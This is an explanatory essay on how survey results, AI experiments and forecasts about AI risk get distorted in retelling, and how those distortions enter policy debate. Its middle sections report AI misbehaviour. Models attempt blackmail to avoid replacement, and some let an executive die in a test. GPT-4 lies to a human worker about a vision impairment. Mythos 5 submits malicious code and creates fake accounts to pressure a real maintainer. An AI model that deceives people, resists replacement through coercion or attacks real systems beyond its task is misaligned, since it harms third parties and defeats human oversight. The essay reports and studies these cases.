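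The UCL survey analysed responses from 53% more people than the 2023 ESPAI did, but a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when some kinds of people are less likely to reply. The UCL team offered no payment and acknowledges that its respondents were unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly. It also drew on a wider population, including social scientists who study AI and engineers who apply it, so "AI researchers" means something slightly different in each survey.

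The last row of the table is almost identical to the 3.8% that Sundin used against the "half of researchers" claim. Anyone who dismissed that claim because of its 4% response rate would also have to dismiss "only 3%". The case against "only 3%" would be slightly stronger, because the UCL team invited all 99,516 people to answer the question, whereas AI Impacts showed the loss-of-control version to only some of its respondents.

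### Why both findings can be true

Suppose that 100 researchers each give a 5% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 90% chance to AI filling the next election with fake videos. Their median answer will be 5% in a survey on the probability of extinction or disempowerment, but all 100 may name the fake videos in a survey on their greatest worry. The results differ even though every researcher answered honestly and held the same opinions in both surveys.

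The ESPAI results suggest that many real researchers think this way. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the list by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. The two surveys also had similar results on optimism. In the UCL study, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

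The form of the question still affects the results. Dietterich has a point that asking about extinction puts the idea in people's minds. The UCL question avoids this, but it allowed only one worry, so the survey didn't record anyone's second or third. Researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable, about half the sample, were more likely to name existential risk or alignment, at 5% compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The survey can't show how many of the other 95% in that first group also worried about losing control of AI.

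Asking researchers about a danger directly is a better way to find out how many worry about it at all. The ESPAI list comes closest to doing this. More than 30% of respondents said that a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, although such a catastrophe needn't be existential.

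## Warnings, experiments and forecasts that changed in the retelling

Survey figures lose their conditions as people repeat them, and so do stories about particular AI systems and forecasts. Four of these stories come up often in arguments about alignment: the language model OpenAI held back in 2019, the chatbot that got a human to solve a puzzle for it, the models that resorted to blackmail, and the forecast that supposedly set the end of the world for 2027.

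### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It thought people might use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI did not suggest that GPT-2 might act on its own or escape human control, and the post does not use the word "dangerous".

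OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. It also described GPT-2's failings, such as writing about fires burning under water.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full model's size, and the next, in May, was roughly a quarter. Selected research institutions could study the larger versions. *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises what OpenAI reported after six months. The company had found no malicious use of the released versions, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Its partners' research had also found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as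 New York Times articles. OpenAI released the full model that November.

The usual retelling is that OpenAI declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". AbuAssar, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, puts those words in quotation marks as the company's verdict. The phrase slightly overstates the February decision, in which OpenAI withheld the model because of what people might do with it. The stronger version, that OpenAI thought the model too dangerous to exist, is wrong, and it omits the company's doubts. OpenAI had built the model, listed uses for it such as writing assistants and translation, and shared it with partners by May.

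Some critics of the decision pointed out at the time that Photoshop had made fake media possible long before. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fakes had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The six-month report didn't settle the matter, because OpenAI would have found no misuse whether its caution had worked or there had been little to worry about. The five replications are better evidence for the critics, because they show that withholding the model did not stop others from getting the technology.

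### The worker and the CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. In March 2023 OpenAI described a test in which GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

GPT-4's testers gave it a goal and described the obstacle it faced, but in the popular version it ran into the obstacle, came up with the idea of hiring a human and carried it out alone. The testers worked for ARC Evals, then part of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. According to the transcript ARC Evals published, they set GPT-4 the overall goal of replicating and adapting autonomously, which includes gaining resources. They told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs because it couldn't process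 images or audio, and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, but would have to solve a CAPTCHA to open an account.

| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The overall goal | Testers |
| The login details for TaskRabbit | Testers |
| The plan to use a CAPTCHA-solving service | Testers |
| The task of hiring a worker | Testers |
| The conversation with the worker | GPT-4 |
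| The false excuse | GPT-4, after testers prompted it to reason aloud |

The popular version wrongly credits the model with the testers' plan and omits their conclusion. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations*, Barnes wrote that her team did not think current systems were capable enough to pose the risks it was testing for, although that could change quickly. Someone who tells the CAPTCHA story as proof that GPT-4 was close to escaping human control is drawing a conclusion the testers rejected.

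GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie about having a disability itself, so sceptics go too far if they say that the humans did everything. Nothing in the published account shows anyone telling it to make that claim, though ARC Evals redacted the exact wording of its prompts, so outsiders can't rule out an accidental hint. The lie matters more for alignment than the hiring does, because a user who asks an assistant to hire someone may not want it to deceive that person. A single conversation can't show how often GPT-4 would have done this.

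### Models that resorted to blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page report on its safety tests. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at an invented company. Some of the emails it could read suggested that an engineer would soon replace it with another system, and others revealed that the engineer was having an affair. The testers wrote the scenario so that Claude's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. Even when the emails said that the new system shared Claude's values and was more capable, Claude attempted blackmail in 84% of runs. Anthropic also reported that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

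Axios' headline *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is accurate, and the article explains that the emails were fictional. But someone who read only the headline could have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real engineer. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison said the finding had unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention.

A month later Anthropic published a broader study of 16 models from several companies. The models read company emails and could take actions of their own in simulated workplaces. Fortune (2025) reported these blackmail rates:

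| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Anthropic's own summary, which Willison quotes, says that models from every developer behaved harmfully "in at least some cases" when that was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". The headline *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* omits both qualifications, and the word "will" turns an experimental result into a forecast. The article itself is much better. It explains that a model in a real workplace would have many other options, that Anthropic did not consider the behaviour typical or likely in current use, and that the rates changed when Anthropic changed the details of the experiment.

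A year later, The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", but Claude had chosen blackmail in 96% of runs of a single scenario. The newspaper also attributed the figure to tests before Claude's release, apparently combining the May report with the June study.

To estimate the risk in ordinary use from such a rate, one would also need to know how often similar situations come up. Suppose one comes up once in every 10 million conversations, and the model attempts blackmail 96% of the time. That is about one attempt per 10.4 million conversations, which sounds negligible, but it would mean nearly ten attempts a day if people had 100 million conversations with the model daily. The conversation figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in the test. Nobody can infer a real-world rate,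 reassuring or frightening, from the 96% alone.

People who want to dismiss the blackmail tests can misleadingly quote Anthropic's description of one of its experiments as "extremely contrived". As Fortune makes clear, the phrase referred to a more extreme scenario, in which a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Under some conditions, a majority of models took actions that led to his death. Anthropic considered this situation "even less probable" than the blackmail one, so it evidently thought the blackmail scenario improbable too. But the tests were meant to find out whether models would act against their employer when they had a motive and an opportunity, and the models often did.

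### The forecast for 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In one ending the companies race ahead, and in the other they slow down. The authors called their scenario "one of many possible futures", though they also said they aimed to predict accurately.

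In January 2026 several publications reported that Kokotajlo had backed down from an earlier prediction. According to *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc., he had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and now expected superintelligence in 2034. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of "Humanity's End".

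The Inc. article's April 2027 date for the end of the world is badly wrong. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander writes that a misaligned AI might move against people "as early as 2030". It would first need to automate enough of the economy to survive without them, a condition the Inc. article omits. In the scenario's other ending, people get the AI under control, and a small group of executives and officials holds most of the power.

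The argument about whether the authors had predicted superintelligence for 2027 is more complicated, because a forecast can be summarised by its *mode* or its *median*. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%.

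Alexander explained this when the scenario came out. He asked whether the authors really thought things would move so fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in reply to the January articles, gives Kokotajlo's and co-author Eli Lifland's medians for AGI, defined there as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

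| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The critics were right that the authors had moved their dates back. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the authors assume in their chart, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. But comparing the old mode, 2027, with the new date of 2034 makes the shift look like seven years. AI Futures Project also found that several newspapers had taken a date from its website that was calculated with Lifland's settings and attributed it to his co-author Kokotajlo.

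The January forecasts were also very uncertain. The team wrote that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year", and the two medians in the table are four years apart. A forecast with a median in the 2030s can still include a real chance of 2027. The range was wide even for a more modest milestone, an AI good enough that a company would rather lose its human programmers than give up AI. In August 2026 another member of the team, Brendan Halstead, put the chance of reaching that milestone at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

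*AI 2027* was easy to mistake for a median forecast because it had a year in its title and its foreword had no note on the difference between mode and median until November 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to describe the timelines it thought most likely, "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever". He put the chance that an AI would have the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, so a journalist who reported that he had expected AGI by 2027 would have been right about his earlier view.

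The story that the forecasters were retreating soon went out of date. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the events that the scenario placed in the 21 months between its publication and the start of 2027 would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), until the end of 2027. They later raised the estimate to 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated programmer from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

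The largest change came in November. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. All the authors now expected an AI better than the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AGI before 2028, in the sense used in the table, at between 35% and 65%.

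Retellings began to drop that forecast's qualifications almost immediately. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reported the range of 35% to 65% accurately but then wrote, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". Some of the forecasters must have thought it less likely than not. But they had titled their post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is at least as confident as Tadepalli's summary. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, kept more of the uncertainty, with a headline that said superintelligent AI "may" arrive as soon as next year.

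Tadepalli's disagreement doesn't depend on his summary. He argues that METR measured how far AI is speeding up AI research, which is not evidence that an AI researcher would quickly become better than experts at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that an AI can't collect from inside a computer. He also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. Sceptics may be right about 2027, but as of December 2026 it is too early to call the forecast a success or a failure.

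### The "cried wolf" argument

Critics of alignment research often use old warnings to discredit new ones. They argue that if OpenAI was wrong to fear GPT-2, and *AI 2027* had to push back its dates, there is little reason to believe the next alarm. According to Marketing AI Institute, some sceptics claimed victory after the 2025 revision to *AI 2027*. One was the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had said from the start that the scenario would not come true by 2027. He also complained that the United States was building national policy around a flawed timeline. The GPT-2 episode is especially useful to anyone who distrusts Anthropic, because OpenAI's announcement had seven authors, and three of them, including Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic.

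Past mistakes are a good reason to trust a forecaster less, but they seldom justify ignoring a warning altogether. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and the forecaster warns about 90% of real dangers. If the forecaster also warns about 10% of harmless cases, real and false alarms are equally common (0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1), so a warning raises the chance of danger to 50%. If the forecaster warns about half of harmless cases, a warning raises the chance only to about 17% (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.45)), which is still higher than the original 10%.

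The earlier warning also has to be about the same thing as the later one. In 2019 OpenAI said that people might misuse a text generator, but that it wasn't sure. If that was a false alarm, it is some evidence about how OpenAI judges misuse, but very little about whether a far more capable system might escape human control. Marcus had a stronger argument against *AI 2027*, because it forecast the speed of AI progress and its forecasters did move their median dates later. But a revised date does not yet show that the forecast failed, and by November 2026 the same forecasters were moving their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected reactions to that change, some from people who had also moved their dates earlier and many from people who remained sceptical.

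### A test that reached real people

Models can misbehave even in experiments that weren't designed to make them do so, which people may overlook once they learn how artificial the blackmail scenario was or how much help GPT-4 had. In July 2026, while the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

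A retelling of this case could also leave out its conditions. The testers had set the model a hacking task, with internet access and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, but nobody had told it to attack that project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation to find out why it attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

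These findings weaken a common reason for dismissing the blackmail tests, that the model may have realised its situation was fictional. A model can also believe this about a real situation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its situation isn't real.

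## What the errors do to policy debate

Inaccurate accounts of alignment research can affect policy only if policymakers hear them, believe them and act differently as a result. Letters and interviews from 2024 to 2026 leave little doubt that such accounts reach policymakers. Experiments show that reading about AI catastrophe changes opinions a little, although none compared a true account of the field with a false one. There is very little evidence that an error about the field has changed a policy decision.

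### The letters about SB 1047

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), developers who spent over $100 million on training a model would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The bill's examples were a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage and mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction.

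On 7 August Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored harms such as misinformation and discrimination (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied four days later that some opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as "doomers" with Terminator fantasies. He wrote that the bill was about dangers such as engineered diseases and attacks on the power grid, which would be catastrophic but not necessarily existential. He also listed nine other bills before the legislature that dealt with deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms.

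Lofgren had attributed the field's most famous worry to a bill about something else. Her broader complaint was more reasonable, because nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties, and some of the bill's best-known supporters did fear extinction. Two of them, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. But their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* made a conditional claim, warning of severe risks from the next generation of AI "if it is developed without sufficient care and oversight".

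Eight trade and policy groups also confused the danger of AI acting on its own with the danger of people using it to do harm. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), addressed to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". It quoted research, citing a page on the science-news website ScienceDaily, which concluded that language models can't learn independently and so "pose no existential threat to humanity". If correct, that conclusion is a reason not to fear that AI will act on its own. But the groups had just quoted the bill's definition of the harm, the creation or use of a weapon, and a model doesn't need to learn independently to help somebody make one.

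In a letter to the speaker of the state assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, accurately reported "significant disagreement within the AI safety field" about its scope and definitions (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). As an example, they said in a footnote that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The title of the paper they cited, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", covers only the first of those claims and is phrased as a question.

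The errors documented by Brookings are about the bill's text, not alignment research. For instance, critics said developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that their models were safe. The draft at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and said this did not mean full certainty. Lovely's *Lies and deception* describes how disputed claims gained authority as they spread. Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and those members.

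Lovely fiercely criticizes the campaign against the bill, especially the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its letter to Senator Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his aim laudable but argued that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in AI. People could reasonably make that prediction without misreading the bill.

### What Sacks has called "doomer"

David Sacks, a technology investor, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The campaign group Revolving Door Project reports in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that by July 2026 he had left that post and was co-chair of the President's council on science and technology. The group also lists AI companies among his firm's investments.

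Sacks has applied the word "doomer" to several different things. *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears* (Struyk) reports that he dismissed a forecast that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. In August 2025 he entered the "doomer" debate with a widely discussed post on X (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). By November he was talking about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the headline of Roytburg (2025), *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, mockingly describes as a $1 billion plot to brainwash the public.

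Journalists have also used the word "doomer" loosely. When Sacks complained in January 2026 that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, Bove (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually do more harm than good. People who have never worried about extinction could hold that view.

In September 2026 Sacks said of the worry, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Two days later, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was "orchestrated". The resignation had prompted new interest in AI reform.

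When one label covers unemployment forecasts, fear of extinction and an organised campaign, listeners will tend to attribute one group's views to another. Amodei uses "doomerism" for quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, including the belief that doom is inevitable. But he expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, which is close to the kind of forecast Sacks dismissed. Wealthy donors have paid for a lot of alignment research, but that doesn't show that anyone orchestrated a resignation. All these remarks come from news reports, so they are good evidence of how an official talks about critics but not of why the White House adopted any policy.

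### Who wants AI to make the decisions

Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

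Most of these statements are compatible. Axios was describing some employees, and Amodei was describing himself. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, but this is a claim about its product and doesn't contradict a report about what its staff believe. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions, so Amodei could have made the remarks Axios cites and still oppose government by AI.

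The Axios headline about AI leaders clashing over "surrendering human free will" is harder to defend. Someone who lets a car drive has not surrendered free will, and an employee who expects people to hand over power may dread it. Readers would need the employees' exact words to know whether they were making a forecast or a recommendation, and the context of Amodei's remarks to know whether he was talking about tasks or about government. Statements by Anthropic's competitors can't settle either question. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both supported keeping humans in charge without naming Anthropic, and people could easily have inferred that Anthropic wanted the opposite.

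### What extinction headlines do to opinion

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line. The best test of the critics' claim so far is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

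Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, another saw five about its present harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

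Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For *capability*, they judged how likely AI was to cause, or be able to cause, each outcome. For *likelihood*, they judged whether it would happen within ten years, and for *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

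| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
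| Capability, immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Only the impact rating in Study 2 fell, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't fall again in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was more able to cause immediate harms than existential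 ones, and more likely to, though they rated the impact of the two about equally.

The paper's title is stronger than its results, since the researchers report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was also more careful than the title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The researchers also make a small error when they write that the 5% median from a survey of machine-learning researchers "is now referred to as 'p(doom)'", because p(doom) can be anybody's estimate.

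A longer, more personal encounter may have a larger effect than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk with a lecture and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. An audience that starts at 50% is not typical of the public. The estimates are also conditional on unimpeded development, which a headline could easily leave out.

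Raising people's estimates of existential risk may not move them to act. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with two partner organisations, argues that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public action. In a test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children performed best. The test measured what moves people to act, so its results are compatible with the small changes in belief that Hoes and Gilardi found.

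None of these studies tested the effects of the errors themselves. A researcher could give some participants an accurate survey result, tell others that "AI researchers say we are all going to die", and compare the two groups' trust in the field and support for regulation.

### Hearings, grants and the limits of a survey

Survey participants don't have to choose between the two kinds of risk and can rate both 9 out of 10, but legislators have a limited number of hearings and foundations have limited budgets. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions after one brief exposure, while legislators may hear from lobbyists, staff and constituents for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

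It also matters whether "distraction" means a smaller share of attention or a smaller amount. Suppose a committee held ten hearings on AI last year, nine about present harms and one about extinction. This year, alarm about extinction leads it to hold twenty, twelve about present harms and eight about extinction. The share for present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number has risen from nine to twelve. Critics who call this distraction and defenders who deny it could both cite correct figures.

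The evidence from 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was suddenly in the news, mostly suggests that present harms did not lose funding or policy attention. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing processes were better suited to addressing present harms.

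In a forum post from late 2023, someone who works on AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side gathered these facts and also examined Google searches. Search interest in organisations that work on present harms generally held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. In a simple statistical model, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright, slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, and no clear change for most other topics. The writer called this weak evidence, since other events could have affected both kinds of search. Grants also take months to arrange, so funding could have shifted later.

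*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction claim step by step. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which in turn draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the fear. Even if the talk did attract money, it doesn't follow that anyone did less about present harms.

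### Whether there are two camps

The distraction claim is easiest to believe if the people who worry about AI belong to two rival camps, one concerned with present harms such as bias and the other with extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this picture in detail and then debunks it.

The picture of two opposing groups has some basis. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and researchers who work on present harms criticised it for emphasising speculative risks. Bristow and colleagues accept that the two groups differ in their values, their academic backgrounds and how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. But they also found that neither group trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and that both support many of the same policies.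 Many people fit neither stereotype, and people within each group disagree about open-source AI and about whether companies benefit from talk of extinction.

Another common division is between "doomers" and accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark, who had written in TIME about the risk of extinction, and Steven Pinker, who had argued that extinction scenarios rest on a confused idea of intelligence. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

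People in two consistently hostile camps would be unlikely to sign the same statement, particularly one about a company that safety researchers founded, so the statement is good evidence that a person's camp doesn't determine their opinion on every question. It is weak evidence that the signers would support the same law, because they needed to agree only about Anthropic. A safety researcher might sign because the company is racing, and an accelerationist because it warns others against racing.

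### Whether errors changed the veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) never mentions doomers or extinction. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He probably would not have written that if he had accepted the caricature of the bill's supporters.

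The one possible sign of Lofgren's influence on Newsom is a phrase they both used, "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". She used it to describe the regulation she supported, and he used it to describe the work of a federal institute. The eight-word match suggests that somebody in Newsom's office had read her letter, though both could have taken the phrase from elsewhere. Lofgren welcomed the veto and referred to her letters in a statement from House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Even if her letter did persuade him, it may have done so through its accurate points about immature safety standards and open-source software rather than its errors.

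Brookings has better evidence of an error that changed the text of the bill. It says the false claim about proving safety "likely played a role" in replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which probably made the bill less strict. But that error was about what the bill required, not what alignment researchers believe. Anthropic requested the amendment that Brookings considers most significant, and got it without needing to misrepresent anyone. That amendment stopped the state from suing over negligence until critical harm had happened or was imminent.

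### Why the politics turned

Amodei blames sensational advocates for the backlash against AI safety after 2023, while Mowshowitz blames economic and political interests. Near the end of his essay, Amodei also blames the money at stake, writing that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", which makes even the simplest restrictions hard to enact. Both causes may have contributed, since lobbyists can use their opponents' most extreme statements against them.

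If sensational advocates were the main cause, hostility should be greatest among people who had heard them. Amodei himself observes that the public is still very concerned about AI risks and that policymakers are the ones who dismiss them, which counts against this explanation unless policymakers paid more attention to the advocates. The timing doesn't fit very well either, since Biden issued his order seven months after Yudkowsky's TIME article appeared in March 2023, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. An experiment could test the idea by giving people either a sensational article or a sober one and then asking about regulation. Hoes and Gilardi already measured support for AI policies in their second study.

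If industry lobbying was the main cause, opposition should be strongest to measures that cost companies money, and legislators should change position after companies contact them. If partisan politics was the main cause, opinion should divide by party and change when a new government takes office. The two explanations are hard to separate at the federal level because the change of president in 2025 also brought technology investors such as Sacks into government. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) calls the alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley an unlikely but durable marriage of convenience.

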